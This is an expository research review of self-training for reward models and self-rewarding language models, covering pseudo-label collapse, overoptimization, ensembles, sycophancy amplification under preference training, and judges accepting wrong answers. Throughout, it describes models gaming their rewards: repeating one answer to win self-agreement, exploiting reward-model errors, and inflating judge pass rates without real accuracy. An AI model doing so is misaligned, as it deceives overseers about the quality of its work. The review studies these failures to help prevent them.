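The effects of training a model on its own agreement for a long time are clearest in mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times. They used the most common final answer as the pseudo-label and rewarded the model for every solution that reached it. Later votes came from the updated model, so the labels could change during training.

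At its best, this method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. With the third, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, at about the same time as the rewards jumped. The researchers read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

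Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behavior is optimal under the reward. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum score without solving anything. Agreement was a useful sign of correctness before the model was trained to agree, but it became useless once the model learned an easier way to agree than solving the problems.

They tried three remedies:

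- **Fixed labels.** They took the majority votes from the original model once and stored them. Training was much more stable and performed about as well as with changing labels. Repeating one answer no longer pays, because it matches only the problems whose stored label happens to be that answer. The original model's wrong votes remain in the data, however.
- **Easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the original model's votes agreed most. This is a filter based on agreement, and it worked well. Accuracy held up through three passes over the data and came close to the result of training on correct answers to the full set.
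- **Early stopping.** They found the best point to stop with a small set of problems whose answers they knew, 1% of the total.

He, Zuo and colleagues observed this collapse with all five measures of agreement or confidence they tested as rewards, though the symptoms differed. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution made answers too short, because every added word lowers that probability, and rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text. Even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

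They also found that accuracy held steady with training sets of 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. In one test, they trained the model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other competition problems improved. A benchmark gain is therefore weak evidence that the pseudo-labels used in training were right.

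### From mathematics to preferences

Agreement is better evidence in mathematics than in preference judgments because wrong answers to a math problem tend to differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer is the most common. A comparison between two responses has only one wrong choice, so a model that is right 40% of the time makes that choice the other 60% of the time, and a majority vote will usually make the mistake look more certain.

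The collapse may carry over less directly. He, Zuo and colleagues leave general self-rewarding methods, which judge open-ended responses, outside their analysis. In the mathematics experiments, the model being rewarded for its answers also produced the votes that set the labels, and those labels could change at every step. The reward-model loop that He, Wang and colleagues use is closer to the fixed-label version, which stayed stable, because its pseudo-labels change only between rounds and its seed labels never change. In such a loop, early mistakes that persist are a more likely problem than labels that suddenly become meaningless.

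A reward model could reach perfect agreement without judging quality. It could always choose the first response, although swapping the order would expose that rule. It could also always choose the longer response, and its choices would then agree across swapped orders, repeated samples and any number of training rounds.

The closest evidence on judges comes from *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). One language model wrote questions about long documents, answered them, and judged whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. It judged each answer eight times, and training rewarded the verdicts that matched the majority. To limit errors, the researchers trained the judge mostly on cases where the majority verdict matched a simple check for whether the reference answer appeared in the model's answer.

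With this check, the system averaged 47.2% on tests of long-document understanding. Without it, the system averaged 45.7%, below the 46.8% it reached when the judge was not trained at all. These are small differences from one model, but they suggest that a judge can become less reliable by learning from its own votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the end point of this drift as a judge that accepts every answer. The check used a rule that applied only to answers containing particular words, and no such rule exists for most preference judgments.

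## What the reward-model experiments measured

He and colleagues ran the most complete early test of self-training for reward models. They pooled eight public datasets into about 700,000 labeled pairs, hid most of the labels, and measured how much of the lost accuracy self-training could recover. They kept one-sixteenth of the labels for Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a quarter for Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion. The third model, PairRM, has 0.4 billion parameters but was already a reward model, so they gave it no new labels and trained it entirely on its own pseudo-labels for a separate dataset.

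The scores below are percentages correct on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed labels | 43,750 | 175,000 | 0 |
| Before self-training | 68.8 | 52.4 | 58.0 |
| After round 1 | 79.0 | 55.3 | 68.7 |
| After round 2 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 69.0 |
| After round 3 | 84.2 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Trained on all the labels | 86.2 | 65.8 | – |

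One way to read the table is to ask how much of the gap between the seed-only model and the fully labeled one self-training closed:

Llama3-8B: (84.19 − 68.83) / (86.21 − 68.83) = 88%

Gemma-2B: (62.54 − 52.44) / (65.76 − 52.44) = 76%

These are good results, but the 88% figure overstates the saving. He and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B on a quarter of the labels without self-training, and it scored 83.7%. Self-training from one-sixteenth of the labels therefore did about as well as labeling four times as many pairs. That saves roughly 130,000 labels, far fewer than the 656,000 they hid. They started Llama3-8B from one-sixteenth because a quarter left little room for improvement.

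The most encouraging results are in the Safety category. Gemma-2B started at 31.4% and PairRM at 39.8%, both well below chance, so both were mostly choosing the wrong response. Self-training raised Gemma-2B to 53.8% and PairRM to 88.9%. He and colleagues suspect that PairRM's original training had lacked safety data. Gemma-2B reached 61.8% when it trained on all the labels, so those labels favored the right responses and the seed sample had taught it too little. Self-training can evidently correct that kind of fault, even when the initial model is wrong more often than right.

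Gemma-2B was a very weak first model and still improved, which is also some reassurance about the acknowledged limitation that a weak first model may spread its errors. The improvement was uneven, though. Its Reasoning score fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round and then rose to 68.1% in the second, so stopping after one round would have left it worse at reasoning.

Gemma-2B's calibration improved as well. Before self-training, it was under-confident, especially on predictions between 20% and 80%. After three rounds, its stated probabilities were much closer to its actual accuracy. He et al. credit the confidence threshold. Another possible explanation is that hard pseudo-labels widen score gaps, which corrects under-confidence but could make a well-calibrated model overconfident. "Accuracy" in these curves also means agreement with the hidden labels, so a model can be perfectly calibrated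 by this measure and still reproduce its labelers' mistakes.

### Chat Hard in three models

The Chat Hard category has 456 pairs. He et al. describe it as favoring simpler responses, while the ordinary Chat category favors longer ones. A reward model that gives longer responses higher scores will therefore do well on Chat and badly on Chat Hard.

| Chat Hard, % correct | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B | PairRM |
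|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 40.8 | 36.0 | 53.3 |
| After round 1 | 52.9 | 37.1 | 43.2 |
| After round 2 | 64.0 | 37.1 | 38.4 |
| After round 3 | 59.2 | 35.7 | 43.0 |
| Trained on all the labels | 65.4 | 37.5 | – |

With 456 pairs, each figure could be off by four or five points, so only the larger movements mean much.

Llama3-8B supports the optimists in that it went from wrong on most of these pairs to right on most of them with no new human judgments. But training on all the labels brought it to 65.4%, so the correct pattern was already in the labels, and a sixteenth of them had been too few to teach it. Self-training therefore corrected the model's mistake rather than one made by the labelers.

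PairRM's results support the pessimists. Its average score rose by 12 points while its Chat Hard score fell by 10, from slightly better than guessing to clearly worse. It got 47 more Chat Hard pairs wrong than before, a decline that a developer who tracked only the average would have missed.

Gemma-2B's result is the strangest. Self-training did not lower its Chat Hard score, which stayed near 36% throughout. But it had scored 50% before any preference training, and training on all 700,000 labels left it at 37.5%, so more labels of the same kind would barely have helped. Self-training nearly matched the fully labeled model, though that model scored below the 50% expected from chance.

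He and colleagues attribute the pattern to limited capacity, arguing that a small model can't satisfy both Chat and Chat Hard, so a gain on one lowers its score on the other. The comparison between Llama3-8B and Gemma-2B fits this well, because the same full set of labels took the larger model to 65.4% and the smaller one to 37.5%. PairRM fits less well. It began with 90.2% on Chat and 53.3% on Chat Hard, so it already had the capacity for both, yet it then lost ten points on Chat Hard while gaining only about one on Chat. Perhaps the 49-point gain on Safety used up the capacity instead. Or perhaps its pseudo-labels strengthened a preference for longer responses, as the theory of spurious features would predict if the first model relied on length heavily or if longer responses usually won in the new pool. The category scores can't separate these explanations. Pairs of equal length would help,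 because a preference for length can't affect the verdict on them.

### Fifteen percent of the labels

Huang and colleagues tested a similar loop on each of four datasets. They trained each first model on 15% of the labels and scored every model on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Each cell gives accuracy before and after self-training, followed in brackets by the accuracy of a model trained on all the labels.

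| Dataset | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | 56.9 → 68.6 (70.5) | 56.0 → 68.1 (68.0) | 59.5 → 70.3 (71.1) |
| Summaries | 58.0 → 68.4 (68.6) | 55.8 → 65.5 (63.6) | 63.2 → 69.2 (71.3) |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 → 74.5 (73.9) | 61.4 → 70.0 (71.3) | 66.5 → 72.7 (74.5) |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0 → 70.8 (69.0) | 68.8 → 70.1 (70.4) | 65.1 → 69.2 (68.7) |

On average, the self-trained models scored only 0.3 points lower than the fully labeled ones, and they scored higher in five of the twelve comparisons. This is stronger evidence that self-training saves labels than the RewardBench averages, because it holds across four kinds of data. Self-trained models can in principle score higher, since pseudo-labels leave out random labeling mistakes, but their largest lead is under two points. For Llama3-8B on Stack Overflow, there were no labels to save, because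 training on all of them did no better than training on 15%. The largest model, Llama2-13B, scored about 1.1 points lower on average with self-training, so the missing labels may matter more as models grow.

The first round of self-training usually helped most. The second added little, and it lowered Llama2-13B's accuracy on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which kept selecting pairs that the model had already mastered. In the third round they chose pairs that the model scored as nearly equal, and accuracy rose again. This weakens the case that a self-training loop is safe as long as it trains only on confident labels, because part of the gain came from pairs that a confidence threshold would have excluded.

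They also offer a theorem that the loop converges and that its predictions become more reliable each round. It rests on two assumptions:

- The first model's predicted probabilities reflect the real quality of the answers "with reasonable accuracy".
- Training uses only pairs whose predicted probabilities differ by more than a threshold, which they take to mean that the labels are reliable.

The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption, that confident labels are reliable. It does not show that a confident blind spot would shrink. It is also only a sketch, and Huang and colleagues say the method still needs a rigorous analysis.

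### The best and worst of 64 responses

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) created clearer pairs rather than using a confidence threshold to discard unclear ones. They trained a first reward model on half of the human labels, then sampled 64 responses from the policy for each remaining prompt. The response that the reward model scored highest became the winner in a new training pair, and the one it scored lowest became the loser. They then trained a second reward model on an equal mix of human and artificial pairs.

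On Reddit summaries and the HH-RLHF dialogues, self-training worked at least as well as adding the other half of the human labels. It raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points, while doubling the amount of human data typically adds about one point. Pace and colleagues give two reasons. The most extreme of the 2,016 possible pairs among 64 responses usually has an obvious winner. The responses also come from the policy that the reward model will later score, whereas the human comparisons often cover responses unlike those the policy writes.

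With only two responses per prompt, the method reduces to self-training without a filter. This made the reward model worse, although theory suggested that unfiltered pseudo-labels would change very little.

Pace and colleagues prove that if the first model's predicted probability is never more than ε away from the true one, then with enough responses the extreme pair is labeled correctly with probability at least 1 − 2ε. When ε is 0.1, that is at least 80%. Because ε must cover the model's largest error, one bad prediction can make the bound useless. Suppose the model assigns a 90% chance of winning to a response that confidently states a wrong dose, and well-informed people would choose that response 10% of the time. Then ε is at least 0.8, and the lower bound on the probability of a correct label is −60% or less.

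Selecting extreme responses could favor the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 2% of responses have a flaw that the reward model badly overrates. With two responses per prompt, about 4% of prompts produce a flawed one. With 64, about 73% do, and the reward model will tend to pick it as the best. Pace and colleagues recognized this danger and looked for a downturn as the number of responses grew, but they found none up to 64. As judged by GPT-4, the labels kept getting more accurate. That is decent evidence against a common flaw of this kind, though not against one that GPT-4 shares.

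The result I would most want to see followed up concerns repeated rounds.

Pace and colleagues used the second reward model to label pairs for a third. Its accuracy gains on held-out human labels shrank, but separate judges rated the responses it picked as the best of 64 higher than before. They conclude that the reward model was adapting to the policy's own responses, which the human test pairs don't cover. The results are also consistent with the reward model and the judges sharing a preference that the human labelers lacked.

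### Adding written reasons

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *GRAM-R²*, with a reward model that writes its reasons before its verdict. They began with a million labeled pairs without reasons. To supply the reasons, they trained a second model on 40,500 pairs for which people had written explanations. Given a pair and its label, this second model writes an argument for the label.

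The loop then ran for three rounds on new questions from Stack Exchange. In each round, the reward model labeled about 750,000 pairs by majority vote, a confidence filter kept 500,000 of them, and the second model wrote the reasons. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same million labels. On JudgeBench, another test of judging ability, it scored 81.0% against 76.9%.

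A version that used the pseudo-labels without any written reasons scored 80.4% on RM-Bench, only 1.2 points above the ordinary model. The other 5.3 points of the gain appeared only with the reasons. People had written the explanations that the second model learned from, so the ordinary model lacked some human input as well as the pseudo-labels, and comparing the two does not fully isolate the effect of self-training. Accuracy peaked when Wang and colleagues kept 500,000 pairs per round. They chose that number from scores on the same two benchmarks, which probably inflates the final results a little.

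Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on mathematics and 8.1 on code, but by only 1.2 on chat. Self-training seems to have helped most on tasks with right or wrong answers and least on tasks judged by people's preferences.

Written reasons can't be used to catch a wrong label in this design, because the second model receives the label first and then writes an argument for it. If the reward model has picked the wrong dose, the second model will write the best case it can for that dose. The remaining checks remove reasons that are too long, badly formatted or inconsistent with the label, so they don't remove a persuasive argument for a wrong label.

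### One user at a time

Xu and colleagues tested self-training where labels are scarcest, with as few as 25 comparisons from each person in the training group. Their unlabeled pool contains single responses instead of pairs, so the reward model has to judge each response as good or bad by its score alone. Suppose it scores two responses to one prompt at 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt at 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any single cutoff between "good" and "bad" will misjudge at least one response. Ordinary training doesn't fix this because it depends only on the score gap within each pair.

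To solve this, they penalize the square of each pair's average score, which pulls the scores in both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. They then estimate how likely each user is to choose a response with a given score, and keep only the confident cases. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) also labels single responses with a cutoff, but uses the same cutoff for every user. Its theorem assumes that the model can already separate good responses from bad ones by a sufficient margin.

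With the correction, adding pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for users in the training group and by 0 to 0.6 points for new users. Accuracy for the training group fell by 2.9 to 6.5 points when pseudo-labels were added without it. The full method beat all seven rivals on all four benchmarks, but much of its accuracy came from the existing reward model it was built on. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, that model scored 80.3% before any personalized training, and the full method reached 83.0%.

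Xu and colleagues also varied where the unlabeled responses came from. Self-training added 3.2 points when the same language models had written the labeled and unlabeled responses, but 0.7 when different models had written all the unlabeled ones. Most other experiments draw both sets from the same collection, so their results probably overstate what a developer would gain from using a new model's responses.

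The experiments also tested noisy labels, and self-training's lead over the strongest competing method grew as more labels were flipped. But the labels were flipped at random, which is the kind of error that self-training handles best. At the highest setting, half of the labels were wrong, so the labels as a whole held no information about what users prefer. The 6.7-point lead there therefore can't come from learning more about those preferences.

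### What hidden labels can't show

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers take a labeled dataset, hide most of the labels, let the model fill them in, and treat the hidden labels as the truth. This is a sensible way to measure how much human labeling the model saves, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the labelers share.

This measure can even make such a mistake look like success. In the drug-dose example, suppose that a reward model trained on a few of the labels picks the correct dose 35% of the time, and one trained on all of them does so 20% of the time. If self-training lowers the first model's accuracy to 20%, it has closed 100% of the gap to full labeling, so a higher score in this example means more wrong doses.

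How serious this problem is depends on where the test pairs come from. Huang and colleagues tested each model on the dataset it had learned from, so the problem fully applies to their results. On HH-RLHF, their models matched the recorded labels about 70% of the time, whereas the online participants in Wu's study did so 56% of the time. This comparison suggests that a reward model can learn habits peculiar to the original labelers, although the participants may have judged different pairs.

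He and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they tested on RewardBench, which comes from outside their training data. Their results could therefore show that a Gemma-2B model trained on fully labeled data did worse than chance on Chat Hard. Wang and colleagues used a better test still, RM-Bench, which includes pairs in which one response is factually wrong. But none of these benchmarks was designed to test for the mistakes of the people who labeled the training data, so they catch such mistakes only by luck.

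AI models supplied the labels in several datasets. He, Huang and Pace and their colleagues all used UltraFeedback, whose judgments came from GPT-4. So in three of Huang's twelve comparisons, the "human" labels that self-training made unnecessary were GPT-4's. PersonalLLM, one of the four benchmarks in the study of individual users, computes its preferences from the scores of other reward models. HelpSteer2 uses human ratings but combines them into simulated users. Reddit summaries and Chatbot Arena contain direct human comparisons. A language model may reproduce another model's preferences more easily than a person's, so results on AI labels are weak evidence of how well self-training extends human judgment.

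Some shared errors, such as a bias towards a response's position, can be detected without an answer key. Liang and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the model gave it in both orders of the two responses. By that standard, a small Qwen3 model scored 59.9% before training, 61.3% after training on human labels, and 65.2% after self-training. Self-training reduced the position bias more than training on human labels did.

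The newest work, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), trains reward models for images and text on pairs that no annotator has judged. It builds on a method for text that treats the real continuation of a web page as the better response and a continuation from another page as the worse one. A scoring layer learned more from such mined pairs than from an equal number of curated, AI-labeled pairs. This approach has no labelers whose errors could spread, but it also has no record of what people wanted, and the choice of pairs determines what the model learns to reward.

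### A test that could show it

An experiment could settle much of this if the researchers knew the right answers and controlled the labelers' mistakes. They could collect several thousand questions with reliable answers, such as drug doses from a reference book, and write a correct response and a confident wrong one to each question. They would mix these pairs with ordinary preference pairs, then alter the labels on the question pairs to favor the wrong response 70% of the time.

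Researchers would then train four reward models: one on a small sample of the altered labels, one that starts from that sample and self-trains, one on all the altered labels, and one on all the correct labels. They would grade the models on dose questions using the reference book rather than the altered labels. If the self-trained model scored higher than the one trained only on the sample, self-training would have corrected a mistake the labelers shared; if it scored lower, self-training would have amplified it. With 1,000 test questions, the margin of error would be about three points.

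Two variations would make the result much more useful. Researchers could change the share of wrong dose labels from 30% to 70%, because the theory predicts that correction becomes much harder once most labels in a region are wrong. They could also scatter the same number of wrong labels randomly across all pairs, to check that any damage comes from the pattern of the errors and not just their number.

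Gaebler and colleagues did part of this by flipping job recommendations towards gender stereotypes, but their reward models did not train on their own labels. Artificial mistakes may also be easier or harder to learn than real ones, so a final version should use hurried people without medical training as labelers and pharmacists with reference books as judges. This would cost more than hiding labels in an existing dataset, but only the test questions would need expert answers.

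## How policies exploit the errors that remain

Most of the experiments described so far tested reward models on fixed sets of response pairs. When developers train a policy on a reward model, the responses change. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. An error that affects a few test pairs can therefore end up affecting most of what the policy writes, even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

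### From 2% of responses to nearly all of them

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores 2% of the policy's responses above all the rest. The developer will keep one of these overrated responses whenever the n samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^n.

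| Responses sampled (n) | Chance of keeping an overrated one | KL from the original policy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 16 | 28% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 73% | 3.2 |
| 256 | 99% | 4.5 |

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. Only 3.9% of randomly drawn pairs of responses contain exactly one response from the region, so the error lowers the reward model's accuracy by less than four percentage points.

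Underrating good responses does much less harm than overrating bad ones. If the reward model wrongly ranks 2% of responses below all others, best-of-16 sampling keeps one of them only when all 16 samples belong to that group, which practically never happens. The policy may lose some good responses, but it doesn't learn to produce more bad ones.

In reinforcement learning, the size of the error matters too. Under the objective given earlier (expected score minus α times the KL penalty), the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/α), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If α = 1 and the overrated 2% score higher than everything else by a fixed gap, a gap of 2 raises their share to 13%, a gap of 4 to 53%, and a gap of 8 to 98%.

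### When a higher score stops helping

Overoptimization occurs when raising the reward model's score stops improving the outcome people wanted, or makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

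The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

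Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also explain why the gold score can fall instead of leveling off. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true score plus independent random noise with the same variance as the true score. Selecting responses that score two points higher then gains one true point on average, because half of the gain is noise. Under simple assumptions, this noise never makes the true score fall, so they attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that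 longer answers are better because this was true of every answer it saw. If the policy then writes answers so long that the rule no longer holds, further optimization can lower the true score.

In this setup the gold model is right by definition, so the experiment leaves out mistakes in the labels. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If labelers prefer confident answers about drug doses, a gold model that copies that preference will give a policy higher scores as its answers get worse.

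Policies also exploit errors in newer reward models that write out their reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing and rated them with a 32-billion-parameter reference model trained on votes on Reddit stories. Training raised one 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference model from 60.0% to 83.2% on fixed pairs of stories. The policy trained on that judge's verdicts reached a reference rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which is computed from wins and losses, but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the original, less accurate judge was rated 542.

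Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning agreed with the reference less often on the fixed pairs than judges that reasoned, yet they produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in training, so the cause is unclear. The reference is a learned model that matched held-out votes 79% of the time, so its ratings are not human verdicts. Even so, the result weakens the case that the accuracy gains reported for self-trained reward models lead to better policies.

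### Ensembles and the errors they share

If one reward model overrates a response, another may not. An ensemble uses this by combining several models' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried several ways of combining them. One takes the lowest of the five scores. Another takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

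combined score = average − λ × variance

The experiments used training data with 25% of the pairs randomly mislabeled, to imitate disagreement among human labelers. The two cautious ensemble methods prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, and ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over single models. Simply averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization with the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance.

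Taking the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overrate the response. This experiment used random mislabeling, so it didn't test mistakes that labelers make consistently. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

The 2023 paper "Helping or Herding?" pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained each one as a reward model five times with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed about the responses that optimization favored. Two models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, so ensembles worked better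 when their members had different pretraining. On summaries of Reddit posts, the best-of-n choices of these ensembles beat the original policy's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

Different pretraining still did not make the reward models in each ensemble varied enough. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, though lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained another policy to be factually consistent, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five members of each ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so combining their scores didn't help. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls,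 but that their members can extrapolate in the same wrong way to responses far from the training data.

### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when policy training makes one particular bias worse. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Let p be the share of agreeing responses before training. For the ideal policy:

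change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(score/α) among agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average among correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If every agreeing response scores one point higher and α is 1, a policy that agreed with the user 30% of the time before training will agree 54% of the time afterward. One that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%, so a policy that already corrects the user almost every time has some protection.

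With weak optimization, comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses is enough to predict whether sycophancy will increase. Strong optimization gives more weight to extreme scores, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting responses score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the score difference to the labels. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they consider the log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing one, which is the logarithm of the probability that they choose it divided by the probability that they don't. If the average over all pairs is positive, agreeing responses get a higher average score. This holds exactly when the Bradley–Terry model fits the labelers' choices and the number of labels is unlimited. Otherwise, labelers' bias toward agreement must be large enough to outweigh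 the reward model's errors of fit.

A reward model can favor correction on average even when labelers choose the agreeing response in most comparisons. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time on nine tenths of the pairs, and 1% of the time on the remaining tenth, where the correction is excellent. The agreeing response wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model will slightly favor correction on average.

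Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of several factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's reply. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling became more sycophantic as n grew. On the remaining majority, where the reward models favored correction, it became less sycophantic, as the theory predicts.

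They also derive the smallest change that would stop the increase, a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs equal to α × log(m₁/m₀) whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. They did not test this penalty, which would require a detector for such agreement, and a policy trained against the detector could also exploit the detector's mistakes.

### A hidden answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a model's verdicts on its own answers remain useful once they serve as the reward. Qwen3 models answered grade-school math problems, judged the answers, and trained on the verdicts. Zhou checked every answer against a key that neither the judge nor the training process could use. In the main experiment, the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, which kept their accuracy low.

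For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. The share of wrong answers accepted also rose for judges from other model families, which had no part in the training, from 0.48 to 0.57 for a Llama judge and from 0.76 to 0.92 for a Gemma judge. When Zhou required judges from all three families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

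A simple change to the judging procedure nearly eliminated the problem. A Qwen judge told to recompute the solution before scoring still accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to commit to its own answer first and could accept only a match, even though it could still see the submitted answer. The judge could already solve the problems, but seeing an answer had biased its scoring. This remedy requires a judge that can do the task, and in a related test on programming problems, committing first made the weakest judge slightly worse. It also requires a single answer to match, which many preference judgments don't have.

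In several other settings, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was small or did not grow:

- With step-by-step reasoning, where accuracy was already 0.76–0.88, the judge's pass rate exceeded accuracy by only about 0.09 to 0.13.
- On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model started at 0.89, the pass rate ended slightly below accuracy.
- In two of five training runs with a Gemma model, the pass rate did not rise. The gap in those runs was large from the start, at about 0.4, and stayed near that level.
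- When Zhou replaced the judge with the answer key as the reward, the gap stayed almost the same as before training.

The gaps at high accuracy are small partly because even a judge that accepts every answer can overstate accuracy only by the share of answers that are wrong. The gap can reach 0.8 at 20% accuracy but only 0.1 at 90%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that results depended on the model. Rewards based on majority votes or the model's own confidence eventually failed for every model tested except one specialized in mathematics.

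Zhou's experiment is good evidence that policy training can find errors that several judges share. It does not show what self-training does to a reward model, because the experiment trained a model to write answers rather than judge them.

### What self-training could add

Everything described above, often called reward hacking, can happen with a reward model trained only on human feedback. The worry specific to self-training is lock-in, where the loop makes an existing error more influential and harder to detect before policy training begins.

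Self-training can add weight to an error the reward model already makes, so that a policy trained on it exploits the error more. In the earlier example with 1,000 seed labels, the original reward model favors a well-written falsehood over the true answer by odds of 4 to 1, a score gap of 1.4. One round of self-training raises the odds to 504 to 1 and the gap to 6.2. Suppose that 2% of a policy's responses are such falsehoods, the rest are true answers, and α is 1. Training the policy on the original reward model raises the share of falsehoods to 7.5%, while training the same starting policy on the self-trained model raises it to 91%.

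A developer could easily undo most of that jump. Self-training also widens the score gaps on ordinary pairs, in this example from 2.2 to 6.9, and a developer who noticed this could raise α by the same factor. Falsehoods would then reach about 13%, which is still worse than 7.5% because the reward model's confidence in its mistake has grown faster than its confidence elsewhere. In best-of-n sampling, wider gaps make no difference unless the ranking changes.

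Score gaps have widened in experiments. Huang and colleagues designed their third round to widen the score gaps between similar answers, and it did. In the Gemma-2B experiment by He and colleagues, most predictions on the remaining pairs were close to 50% before self-training and much more confident after it. Because the model's calibration also improved, much of the added confidence was justified on average.

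Hard pseudo-labels can also reverse the reward model's average preference in the sycophancy example, because they record which response won but not by how much. The reward model slightly favored correction, since a few excellent corrections outweighed many narrow wins for agreement. Hard labels would favor agreement on nine tenths of the pairs. If the next model became 95% confident on every pair, the average log-odds for agreement would rise from −0.09 to about +2.4, and policy training would then increase sycophancy. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would instead favor correction, because it would discard the narrow wins and keep only the excellent corrections. The threshold would not help if the reward model were confident that agreeing was better.

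Self-training could also remove the disagreement that makes ensembles useful. Suppose four of five reward models give a flawed response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2. The average is 2 and the variance is 4, so with λ at 0.5 the combined score is zero, and a sound response that all five score at 1 would win. If the developer then trains all five on pseudo-labels chosen by majority vote, and the fifth model also comes to score the flawed response at 3, its combined score rises to 3 and it wins. Using the lowest score instead of the combined score would fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining was enough to make reward models overrate the same responses. They did not test shared pseudo-labels, but those would plausibly have the same effect.

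Liang and colleagues intend ConsistRM's memory of earlier pseudo-labels partly as a guard against reward hacking, and they argue that noise in the early labels matters less as rounds accumulate. But this does not help when the reward model repeats the same mistake in every round.

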